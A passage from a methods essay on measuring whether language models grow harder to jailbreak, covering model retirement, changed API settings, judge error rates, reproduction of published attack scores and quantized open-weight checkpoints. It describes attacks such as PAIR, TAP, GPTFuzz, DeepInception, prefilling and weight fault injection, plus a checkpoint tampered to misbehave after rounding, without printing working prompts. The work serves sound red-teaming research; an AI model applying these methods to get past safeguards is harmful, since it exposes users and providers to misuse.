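Model retirement also limits follow-up tests for other studies. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all four of which have been retired. Their finding that GPT-4 became more resistant to the AIM jailbreak still stands, but nobody with ordinary access can check whether a more recent attack would show the same improvement. Fang and colleagues' grid starts with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and no snapshot of that model is still available, so a row for an attack from this month would be incomplete. Facchini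 tested `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in September 2025 and September 2026, but OpenAI will shut it down in January, which rules out a third round next September.

### The Codex shutdown of 2023

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early model for writing code. (OpenAI now offers a different coding tool under the same name.) OpenAI had never released the model's weights, so researchers had no other way to run it.

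A search described in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The count is rough because it missed papers published elsewhere and work in progress, and may have included papers that mentioned the model without using it.

OpenAI recommended that users switch to GPT-3.5, but a newer model cannot confirm a result obtained with an older one. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, if the newer model doesn't reproduce the result, the original paper may have been wrong or the two models may differ. Similarly, if a jailbreak scored 60% on a retired model and scores 10% on its replacement, the new model may be more resistant, or a lenient judge may have inflated the old score.

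After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that researchers would keep their access to Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). A spokesperson defended the decision by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited beta, separate from the company's widely available models. That was a fair point about what customers could expect, but it did not help anyone who wanted to check a published result. AI Snake Oil objected that researchers had to fill in a form, that OpenAI alone decided who qualified, and that access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's records list the main Codex model a second time, with a shutdown date of January 4, 2024, which is probably when researchers lost access too.

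AI Snake Oil also predicted that the newer models would disappear quickly, because OpenAI then promised to keep snapshots for only three months. The prediction was too pessimistic, since the first GPT-4 snapshot, released six days before the Codex announcement, lasted three years.

### Why retirement blocks claims about trends

The case that retirement undermines claims about jailbreak resistance over time rests on five premises:

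1. To show that a new model resists jailbreaks better than an old one, researchers need to know how well strong attacks work on both.
2. Some of the strongest attacks on the new model appear only after the old one has retired.
3. The success rate of such an attack on the old model cannot be worked out from other scores, so someone has to measure it.
4. Measuring it means sending the attack to the old model.
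5. A retired model whose weights are not public does not answer outside researchers.

It follows that outside researchers cannot establish how much better the new model resists these attacks, or whether it resists them better at all.

The first premise rests on the earlier point that old attacks alone are weak evidence of resistance.

How long a model lasts determines whether the strongest attacks can be tested on it before it is retired. Claude models last 12 to 14 months, so researchers have about a year to invent an attack and try it on one. Someone who finds a new way to jailbreak Claude Fable 5.2 this month can no longer try it on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on November 30, and has until December 11 to try it on GPT-5 and o3. Attacks will keep improving after these models are gone, so the number that can't be tested on retired models grows every year.

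The premise about other scores is the most open to dispute. The earlier example shows only that the three known scores alone do not determine the missing fourth. A researcher might still reasonably estimate it from similar models or attacks, and the strength of a trend claim would then depend on how good the estimate is.

Some researchers can still get access to retired models by special arrangement. Developers can also test old models if they have kept the weights, as Anthropic has committed to doing. Outsiders would then have to trust results reported by a company with an obvious interest in them.

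Retiring a model does not affect comparisons that researchers made while both models were available. If 30 attacks worked less well on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-3.5-Turbo, that result still holds after a shutdown. Newer models may well be more resistant, but outsiders cannot compare them with a retired model on attacks that appeared after its retirement.

### Whether old models still matter

A company choosing a chatbot this month needs to know how well current models resist current attacks. The score of a retired model is of no use for that decision, since nobody can misuse a model that is no longer available.

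A claim that models are getting harder to jailbreak is about old models as well as new ones. Someone who cares only about current models doesn't need to make that claim, so they have no reason to accept weak evidence for it.

Other people do need to know the trend. A regulator deciding whether to rely on voluntary safety work would want to know whether last year's work achieved anything. The current model's score cannot show this, because the 40% in the earlier example could follow a large improvement or none.

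Some retired models also remain in use. AWS kept serving Claude 3 Haiku to paying customers for months after Anthropic had stopped, and the model's safeguards still mattered to those customers.

### Whether a new attack would also beat an old model

Published attacks have tended to work better on older models. If an attack beats a new model, it is therefore sensible to guess that it would also have beaten a retired one, though this may not hold for every attack.

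Even if the assumption always held, it would give only a lower limit on the old model's attack success rate. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time on the new model, it would succeed between 40% and 100% of the time on the old one. The improvement could be anywhere from zero to 60 percentage points, so we still wouldn't know whether resistance had improved or by how much.

The assumption that an older model is never more resistant than a newer one is also close to circular, because researchers run the comparison to find out whether that is true. It was wrong in at least one case, since Claude Fable 5.1 proved easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, Fable 5. If Anthropic had retired Fable 5 before the test, a researcher relying on the assumption would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

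An attack may also need abilities that the older model lacks, as Huang and colleagues' results for smaller models suggest. For example, it might hide a request in a code that only a capable model can decipher.

Let c be the share of requests on which a model manages to follow the attack, and h the share of those on which it then gives a harmful answer. The success rate is

c × h.

Suppose the old model correctly interprets only 10% of the attack requests but gives a harmful answer to 90% of those. The attack's success rate is 9%. The new model correctly interprets 95% of the requests and gives a harmful answer to 42% of those, for a success rate of 40%. The attack works over four times as often on the new model, even though that model's safeguards block a far larger share of the requests it interprets correctly.

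Both figures would be correct, but they measure different things. The old model was harder to exploit, which matters to someone worried about this particular attack. Finding out whether safety training has improved requires looking at h, which means reading the failed answers and perhaps simplifying the attack until the old model can follow it. That takes many more requests to the old model than a single run does, and the model may no longer be available.

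Technical limits can have the same effect. Claude 3 Haiku could write at most about 4,000 tokens in one answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 can write 128,000. If a judge counts only long, complete answers as harmful, the older model may fail to produce one for lack of space. Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, compared with 1,568 for earlier models, so it may be able to read an instruction in small print that Opus 4.6 could not.

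The maximum length of a request may change during a model's life. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted up to a million tokens in a trial that Anthropic ended on April 30, 2026, after which the limit was 200,000. An attack that fills half a million tokens would therefore have returned an error in May, seven months before the model retired.

### Old tests that new models reject

Some older tests also cannot be run unchanged on newer models, because those models reject settings that the tests relied on. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, new Claude models have returned an error if the caller changes the temperature or two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026, removes these settings for every model. To repeat an old test on a model that used to accept these settings, researchers need to request an earlier version of the API.

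Jailbreak studies have often used such settings. Chen and colleagues chose a low temperature to reduce randomness, and Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's output very random. Neither team could repeat its procedure on Opus 4.7. If the old model is still available, researchers can test both models at their default settings. If it has been retired, they have only the old score, which was measured at a setting the new model doesn't have.

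Defaults can change too. The `top_p` setting limits a model's choice to its most likely tokens, as many as are needed for their probabilities to reach a given total. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default total from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. Suppose the first token of a model's answer has a 99.2% probability of being one that leads to a refusal and a 0.5% probability of being one that leads to a harmful answer. Under the old default, a hundred tries would produce the harmful token at least once about 39% of the time. Under the new default, it would never appear, because the refusal token alone reaches the total. An attack that relied on repeated tries would stop working, although the weights and the safeguards were the same. At the time, a researcher could undo the change by setting `top_p` back to 0.999, but this is no longer possible with models from Opus 4.7 onwards.

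Anthropic has also withdrawn prefilling, the option to write the beginning of the model's answer. Models usually refuse in their opening words, so a tester could use prefilling to replace those words and see how the model continued. Anthropic removed the option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fable 5 returns an error if a request uses it. Google's replacements for the Gemini 2.5 models also lack prefilling.

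An error returned because a model does not support prefilling should not count as a refusal. For example, an attack might succeed on 70% of requests to an old model with prefilling and on 20% without it. If the new model returns an error with prefilling, and the attack succeeds on 15% of requests without it, a script that counts errors as failed attacks would show a fall from 70% to zero. The comparable figures are those without prefilling, 20% and 15%, a small difference that might be due to chance.

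The fall to zero does reflect a safer service, because customers can no longer use this attack through the API. But it doesn't measure how the new model would behave if someone obtained the weights or the company restored the option. A careful author comparing models would leave the cell empty and explain in the text that the provider has blocked the attack.

Claude Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, so researchers cannot use it to repeat a test that ran with reasoning switched off. Since Opus 4.7, Claude models have also split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, so a limit of 1,000 tokens now cuts an answer off after about three quarters as much text as before. Some answers may therefore end too early for a judge to count them as harmful.

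OpenAI is closing off a related kind of test, in which researchers fine-tune a model to see whether its safeguards survive. It stopped accepting new organisations for self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

Saved tests may also be lost when a company closes the tool that stores them. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could build and store tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026. Anthropic closed an older testing tool in August, and the replacement does not support the prompts and evaluations that users had saved in the old one. Both companies gave notice, and Anthropic let users export their data. A team that missed the deadline may have lost the exact prompts it needed to repeat a test, even if the model was still running.

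## Using published scores for models that are gone

When researchers can no longer query an old model, they can use its published score instead. If a new model scores lower, some or all of the difference may come from how the two teams ran and scored their tests rather than from greater resistance to jailbreaks.

The researchers cannot change the old test, but they can often copy its conditions in the new one. To do that, they need the old paper to describe those conditions in enough detail, and the tools it used must still be available.

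### What has to match

A model's score depends on the test requests, because models refuse some kinds of request far more reliably than others. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent plain requests to eight open-weight models. Their automated judge found unsafe answers to 1.56% of the requests about violent crimes and 20.31% of those about sexual content. Scores also depend on how a team selects requests. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a trial, so their scores are not comparable with scores on a random sample.

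Two teams can also run different attacks under the same name. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to turn papers into code, and in one experiment they replaced the model that planned the work. The success rate of the GTA attack fell from 100% to 46%, although the agents started from the same paper and published code.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. DeepInception, which wraps a request in a science-fiction story, succeeded 32% of the time with one try per request. A rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 tries. When both had at most five tries, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The team had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on tries may not explain the whole fall. If one paper had reported the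 64% for an old model and another the 16% for a new one, the new model would have seemed 48 points more resistant, even though both figures came from the same model.

Old papers often leave out the system prompt and the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Fang and colleagues' version of an attack called ISA stayed 16 points below the published score even after a second round of corrections. They suspected that the gap came from details such as the format of the system message and the default limit on answer length. When a paper mentions only "default settings", readers have to find out which defaults applied at the time. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their models at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, and the third at 0.6.

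### How the judge changes a score

The judge is often the hardest condition to match. The observed rate, as given earlier, is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the real success rate, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates.

Suppose an old model gave harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90% counts 18 of them as successful jailbreaks. If its false-positive rate is 20%, it also counts 16 of the other 80 responses, and the paper reports a success rate of 34%. A later judge with the same true-positive rate but a false-positive rate of 5% counts 18 and 4, for a rate of 22%. If a new model also gives 20 harmful answers and its testers use the later judge, it will seem 12 points more resistant than the old one.

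A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

α = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For the old paper, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 20%, the correct figure. But the method is sensitive to the error rates. If the researcher believed the false-positive rate was 15%, the estimate would be 25%.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they are for many recent models. If the real rate were 2%, the later judge would report 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the successes it counted would be false. The rate it reported would never average below 5%, however resistant the model.

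Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, independently each time, an attack with 50 tries per request will seem to succeed on 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99^50) even if every try fails. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge on single answers and on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best answer.

### One set of answers, seven scores

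The 330 labelled answers that Huang and colleagues used to test judges show how far judges can disagree. The answers came from 11 attacks on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers had left out explicit refusals. An answer counted as a success if it understood the request and answered it completely. Three people who labelled the same 100 answers agreed closely. Besides existing judges, the researchers tried their own, JailMeter, which extracts the relevant parts of an answer before judging them. The precision and recall they report imply these counts:

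| Judge | Answers counted as jailbreaks | Share of the 330 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 22% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% |
| HarmBench's instructions for a language model | 112 | 34% |
| CodeAttack's instructions for a language model | 115 | 35% |
| ADC's fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier | 116 | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar's instructions for a language model | 305 | 92% |
| I-FSJ's list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard | 0 | 0% |

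Switching from HarmBench's instructions to JailMeter would lower the score from 34% to 22%, nearly the same drop as in the invented example. JailMeter had an advantage here because its designers also chose the definition of success. The disagreement among the other judges does not depend on that advantage.

No fixed correction can convert one judge's scores into another's, because the gap between them depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. For DeepInception, a fine-tuned classifier labeled none of the 150 cases as successes, while a language model judge labeled 56. For the translation attack described earlier, the classifier labeled 94 cases as successes and the language model labeled 4. Nobody checked either judge against human labels in this study, and the two may define success differently.

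Huang and colleagues also found that several attacks succeeded much less often in their tests than in the papers that introduced them. These attacks rephrase the request or split it up, and the target model may answer a milder question than the original. A lenient judge counts such an answer as a success. Comparing an old score from a lenient judge with a new score from a strict one therefore tends to exaggerate progress.

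Their finding that attacks work less well on newer models does not have this problem, because they ran all 12 models themselves and used one judge throughout.

### Judges and attack helpers that retire

Many judges are commercial models, which their providers also retire. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the paper that introduced the PAIR attack, compared six judges. The GPT-4 snapshot `gpt-4-0613` agreed with human labels most often, 88% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) still used the same snapshot. On 100 answers, the snapshot had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, compared with 53.2% for a list of refusal phrases, and both missed 13.2% of the real jailbreaks. These figures imply that about 38 of the answers were real jailbreaks, and that GPT-4 flagged 36 answers as jailbreaks and the list flagged 66.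 The paper appeared in August, and OpenAI shut the snapshot down in October, so a team testing a new model can no longer score it with the judge used in either paper.

This affects much of the literature. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 25 had published scores from a judge hosted by OpenAI. Thirteen of those judges were versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, all now retired, and ten were GPT-4o, whose last snapshots will be retired in January. After that, nobody will be able to use the same judge to add a new model to Fang and colleagues' own grid.

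Giving the old judge's instructions to a different model changes the scores. Huang and colleagues ran JailMeter with several models as the judge, again using the 330 labelled answers. The measured rate would have been 25% with GPT-4o, 19% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% with a small open Qwen model. Because of Google's rerouting, a script that uses `gemini-2.5-flash` as its judge will keep running, but its scores will come from a different model that the researcher has not checked for the task.

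Replacing a judge model with a more capable one can make the scoring less accurate. StrongREJECT is a set of instructions for rating how specific and convincing an answer is. When Huang and colleagues used it with GPT-5.1, the most capable of the four models they tried, it recognised none of the real jailbreaks. They think that stronger models apply its strict criteria more rigidly. A researcher who upgraded the judge could see the measured attack success rate fall to zero with no change in the model under test.

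Commercial judges also have safeguards. In *GuidedBench*, GPT-4o refused to score 2.44% of the answers because of their harmful content, and GPT-4o mini refused 5.5%. The researchers dropped GPT-4o mini and gave the highest marks to the answers that GPT-4o had refused to score. Another team might count those answers as failed attacks. If the provider changed the judge's safeguards, the number of missing scores could change, and so could the reported success rate.

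A judge with public weights avoids these problems because anyone can keep a copy. The PAIR paper uses Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, instead of GPT-4 for this reason and for its low false-positive rate. But a reproducible judge can still be wrong. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a judge that combined Llama Guard with a list of refusal phrases labelled nothing as a jailbreak, so it had no false positives but missed all 73 real jailbreaks. Their own small open judge was right about 95% of the time, close to the 97% for the full version of JailMeter, which runs on GPT-4o mini.

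The attacks often depend on commercial models too. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) scored its attack with an open classifier, but the attack uses GPT-4o mini to help rewrite each request. Without GPT-4o mini, other teams can run only a variant of the attack. Fang and colleagues had to replace the helper model in an attack called ABJ because the original model's provider was no longer available. Their version scored 87%, compared with 82% in the original paper, so the change may have made little difference in that case.

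### How closely published scores can be reproduced

Fang and colleagues' work also gives an idea of how far off a published score can be when a team tries hard to match the original conditions. For each of the 30 attacks, they picked one result from the attack's paper and used the same target model, dataset and attack settings, as far as the paper described them. They kept the original judge where they could and otherwise used GPT-4o, including for three attacks that people had judged.

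On average, the new scores were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this understates the differences because high and low results cancel out. The typical difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 attacks differed by more than 10 points. The new scores ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 points above it.

The procedure also favoured high scores. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, an AI agent looked for mistakes and revised the code, and the team kept the revision if it did at least as well. They did nothing similar for reproductions that scored too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these revisions, the overall average difference would probably have been a point or two below zero.

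A reproduction that scores higher than the original also fails to match it. The reproduction of SATA-MLM, an attack that hides key words in a request, scored 20 points higher than the original. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to better handling of failed attempts and more consistent masking. The new code therefore ran a stronger attack than the one in the paper, so comparing its score on a new model with the published score for an old one would understate any improvement in resistance.

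These differences suggest a rough rule for comparing an old model's published score with a new model's score from a later reproduction. A gap of 5 points is well within the usual error, even before allowing for chance in small samples. A gap of 50 points is much harder to explain as error, provided that the judges are similar.

By mid-January, nobody with ordinary access will be able to repeat the exercise, because the developers' APIs will no longer offer any of the target models. All of them were versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

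### Two releases of the MLCommons benchmark

Scores from successive versions of one benchmark seem easier to compare than scores from unrelated papers. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, measures a "resilience gap", the rise in the share of unsafe answers when a jailbreak is added to the same requests. The average gap was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0, published in October 2026. The version between them, 0.7, developed a classification of attacks and was not a benchmark release.

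Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as an improvement in safety, because the two releases differ in their models, requests, attacks and judge. The choice of models alone could explain most of the fall. Version 1.0 included three smaller models, with an average gap of about 21 points, and five larger ones. The overall average was 7.57, so the larger models must have averaged about zero. If the release had included only the smaller models, the gap would have seemed unchanged since version 0.5.

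The judge in version 1.0 also shows the limits of correcting a score with the formula. On 859 answers with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. With those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, even if all of them are safe. Yet it reported 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Putting the second figure into the formula gives an impossible real rate of minus 42%.

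The judge must therefore have raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge, for example because fewer of them were plain refusals. Error rates measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. To correct an old score, a researcher needs human labels for answers like those behind it.

### An earlier case with toxicity scores

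Researchers who study toxic language had the same problem years earlier. Many scored text with the Perspective API, a free online service that estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful. Its maintainers retrained it from time to time, did not announce every update and offered no access to earlier versions.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) sent old text to the service again. In a public dataset scored before September 2020, the number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

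They also rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that had been running for about six months. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place means least toxic. Another OpenAI model, `text-davinci-002`, kept the same score but dropped three places because other models moved past it. Scores for models that HELM had added recently did not change, since the service had already scored them with its current version. The original ranking therefore partly reflected when each model joined the benchmark.

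UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had a similar problem. Its paper compared it with older methods, whose scores it took from an earlier publication. After rescoring, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked slightly worse relative to the older methods than it had before. Comparing a new jailbreak score with an old published one carries the same risk.

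Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to treat old scores published without outputs as unsafe to compare. They also suggest that ongoing benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the scoring service has changed, and every earlier model needs rescoring. A jailbreak benchmark could do the same with a few hundred saved, human-labeled answers.

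### What saved answers and prompts allow

Saved answers let researchers replace the judge without access to the old model. If a team kept a model's answers from 2024, anyone with permission to read them can score them with a current judge, or have people label them, and then score a new model's answers in the same way. Any difference between the scores then can't come from a change of judge, though it could still come from the judge making more errors on one model's answers than on the other's. MLCommons has kept the answers from version 1.0 and could rescore them with the new judge planned for version 1.1, which would remove one of the differences between the releases.

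Rescoring works less well if the old attack stopped as soon as the old judge reported a success. Suppose an attack had up to twenty tries per request, and the old judge accepted an answer for 60 of 100 requests. A stricter judge confirms 25 of those answers. For the other 35 requests, the attack stopped on a false success, and nobody knows whether a later try would have produced a real one. If the old judge missed no real successes, the correct rate is between 25% and 60%. Reporting 25% could make the old model look much more resistant than it was.

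Researchers can also send saved attack prompts to a new model, even if the helper model that wrote them is no longer available. This gives a reliable score for those exact prompts and is fairest for attacks that use fixed wording. Attacks such as PAIR revise their prompts in response to the target model's answers, so the saved prompts are tailored to the old model. Maple and colleagues found that attacks tuned to one model often transfer poorly to others. A new model may therefore resist the old prompts but still be vulnerable to a fresh run of the same attack.

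Nguyen and colleagues list the records a team should keep, including every prompt and answer in order, failed calls and retries, the system prompt and sampling settings, and the judge's version, instructions and raw scores. They advise keeping the result for each request because a total does not show which requests succeeded. Their own study illustrates the value of such records, since it draws on a thesis that omits a step from its equation for the judge's score and does not fully specify which answers each judge received.

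There are good reasons not to publish all of this. The answers may contain dangerous instructions, the prompts are working attacks, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts. MLCommons shares its prompts, answers and human labels only with authorised auditors and researchers. This allows some independent checking, but MLCommons decides who gets access.

In the earlier grid, saved answers could correct the 60% for the 2024 attack on the 2024 model, and saved prompts could confirm the 5% for the same attack on the 2026 model. Neither can supply x, the success rate of the 2026 attack on the 2024 model, because the 2026 attack's prompts did not exist while the 2024 model was running, so the archive has no answers to them.

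## What open-weight checkpoints can and cannot replace

Researchers can run new attacks on an old model if they have its weights. An open-weight checkpoint is a set of model weights that anyone can download and run. If the 2024 model in the earlier grid had been open-weight, a researcher could run the 2026 attack on it today and measure x directly.

Many of the models that people most want to compare, such as the GPT and Claude models, are closed. Researchers therefore also use open-weight models as stand-ins, assuming that a trend in Llama or Qwen models is informative about GPT. Using an open model's score as evidence about a closed model is much riskier than measuring the open model itself, which mostly requires restoring the right conditions.

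### What a saved checkpoint provides

The weights in a checkpoint stay the same, and anyone can confirm this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different code. Two teams whose files have the same hash tested the same weights, even if they worked years apart. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered a comparable check for an API. A hash only links the researcher's copy to the published file, and does not prove that the developer ever served those weights to customers.

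A checkpoint has no shutdown date, and no provider can suspend a researcher's account for sending it harmful requests. The researcher can try every new attack on it, as often as necessary, with settings that many APIs no longer accept, such as a low temperature or a prefilled answer.

Access to the weights also allows tests that no API user can run. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied small models trained to imitate larger ones. The researchers identified a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. When they removed it, attacks succeeded more often on Gemma and Qwen models but less often on a Llama model. They did not take the Llama result as a sign of better safety.

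*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) tested attacks that alter individual values in the stored weights of three small models. The attack success rate passed 80% within 25 changes to 16-bit weights, but was still below 65% after 150 changes to weights in one 8-bit format. Scores like these need their own rows in the grid, because a model that resists jailbreak prompts may still be easy to break by altering its weights.

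### What has to be saved with the weights

A checkpoint will not behave as it originally did unless the researcher also restores the files and settings around it.

| Item | What it does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins | The model continues the user's text, or refuses less reliably |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Instructions to refuse are missing |
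| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered tokens the model was trained on | The model receives a garbled request |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | Rounding changes some answers |
| Inference software | Runs the calculations | Scores shift slightly, or the model will not load |
| Sampling settings | Control randomness and answer length | Rare harmful answers become more or less common |

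If the developer ran safety classifiers around the model, a researcher would need those as well to reproduce the served system.

On the download page for Grok 2, a 2024 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, the company names the inference software (SGLang, version 0.5.1 or later), specifies an 8-bit format and tells users to apply the correct chat template, but gives no system prompt (xAI, *Grok 2*). xAI publishes prompts for its Grok assistant in a separate repository, so anyone who wants to recreate the 2024 chatbot has to work out which of them, if any, it used. An employee of Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, separately published a tokenizer and chat template for other common software (alvarobartt, *grok-2-tokenizer*). That repository has seven revisions, so a careful paper would name the one it used.

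Template effects can be large and hard to predict. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template* compared fine-tuning with and without the chat template. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning without the template barely changed the attack success rate on either of two tests, while fine-tuning with it raised the rate by 3 points on the first test and 7 on the second. For a 2-billion-parameter model, using the template increased the rise on the first test from 13 points to 37 but reduced it on the second from 9 points to 2.

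These figures concern training, so they don't measure how much a score would change if the template were missing from the test itself. They are a good reason to test this by sending a sample of requests with and without the template.

### How rounding the weights changes refusals

Researchers often round a model's weights, a step called quantization, to fit the model on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits each, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory on a good consumer graphics card. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on such a card at 4 bits. Its attack success rates are therefore for the rounded copies, and the original models might score differently.

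Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, measured the effect on two small Qwen3 models. They sent unsafe requests without any jailbreak and counted how often the model complied:

| Model | 16-bit original | 8-bit | 4-bit, AWQ method | 4-bit, plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.7% | 59.8% | 60.2% | 77.6% |

Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. For the 4B model, even the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% could be chance, since each figure comes from 300 requests. In a second test, with 426 requests and a different judge, plain 4-bit rounding raised the rate from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is less likely to be chance. The unrounded model's rate was 21.2 points higher in the second test than in the first. The researchers attribute this difference, which is larger than the effect of rounding, to the judge.

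The jump for the 1.7B model is probably misleading. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its responses after 4-bit rounding as incoherent because they were so repetitive, up from 3% before rounding. When asked for an insult, the model repeated variations on one phrase. The judge may have counted some of these responses as compliance because they were not refusals.

In other measurements, the effect of rounding also ranges from very small to large. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) reports baseline jailbreak rates for a Llama model of 3.27% at 32 bits and 3.08% at 16. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), a rounding method called GPTQ raised the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.7% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multilingual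 safety test fell only from 83% to 79% in English but roughly halved in Korean and Arabic, so a researcher who tested the rounded copy only in English would have missed the larger drops.

A quantized model's safety depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found in human evaluations of Llama models that a 4-bit method called QUIK lowered safety by less than half a percent. On a multiple-choice safety test, QUIK did better than AWQ for Llama-3.1-8B and worse for another model. A paper that reports only "4-bit" omits the rounding method, which a later team would need to know.

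A copy with rounded weights may also react differently to a new attack. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for text that, added to a request, would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply and the 16-bit original refuse. On requests not used in the search, the gap between the two grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. With a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, the gap was 35.5 points.

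Someone may also tamper with a checkpoint deliberately. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a Llama model altered to refuse 1.5% of harmless requests at full precision, but 21.7% to 29.3% after its weights were rounded to common formats. Someone testing the rounded version might have concluded that the model was unusually cautious. Starting from the developer's own files and recording every conversion is therefore safer than downloading a rounded copy from a stranger.

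Running a model with more bits per parameter does not always bring a researcher closer to the original, because the published weights may already be in low precision. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters. That is only about 4.5 bits per parameter. Holding the weights in memory would alone take twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A university team that can't afford this may have to use a smaller model or round the weights even further.

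### GPT, Llama and Qwen under the same attacks

Liu and colleagues (final version March 2026) directly tested whether open and closed models change together. They ran the same three automated attacks, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, on ten GPT snapshots, 13 Llama models and ten Qwen models. GPTFuzz randomly varies jailbreaks that people wrote. PAIR revises its prompts as it goes, and TAP adds a branching search to PAIR's method.

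The GPT models ran at a temperature of zero and the open models at 0.6, with three runs of each test. GPT-4 judged the answers. Its instructions were lenient and counted even partial information, or a mere willingness to help, as providing what the question asked for. The paper reports how often each model rejected a request. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives these success rates:

| Snapshot | Plain request | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Average of the three attacks |
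|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | 28.7% | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` | 0.0% | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | 2.5% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| `gpt-4-0613` | 46.3% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| `gpt-4-1106-preview` | 8.8% | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% | 47.3% |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 15.0% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% | 33.2% |
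| `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | 30.6% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% | 50.3% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 46.3% | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 31.9% | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 28.1% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

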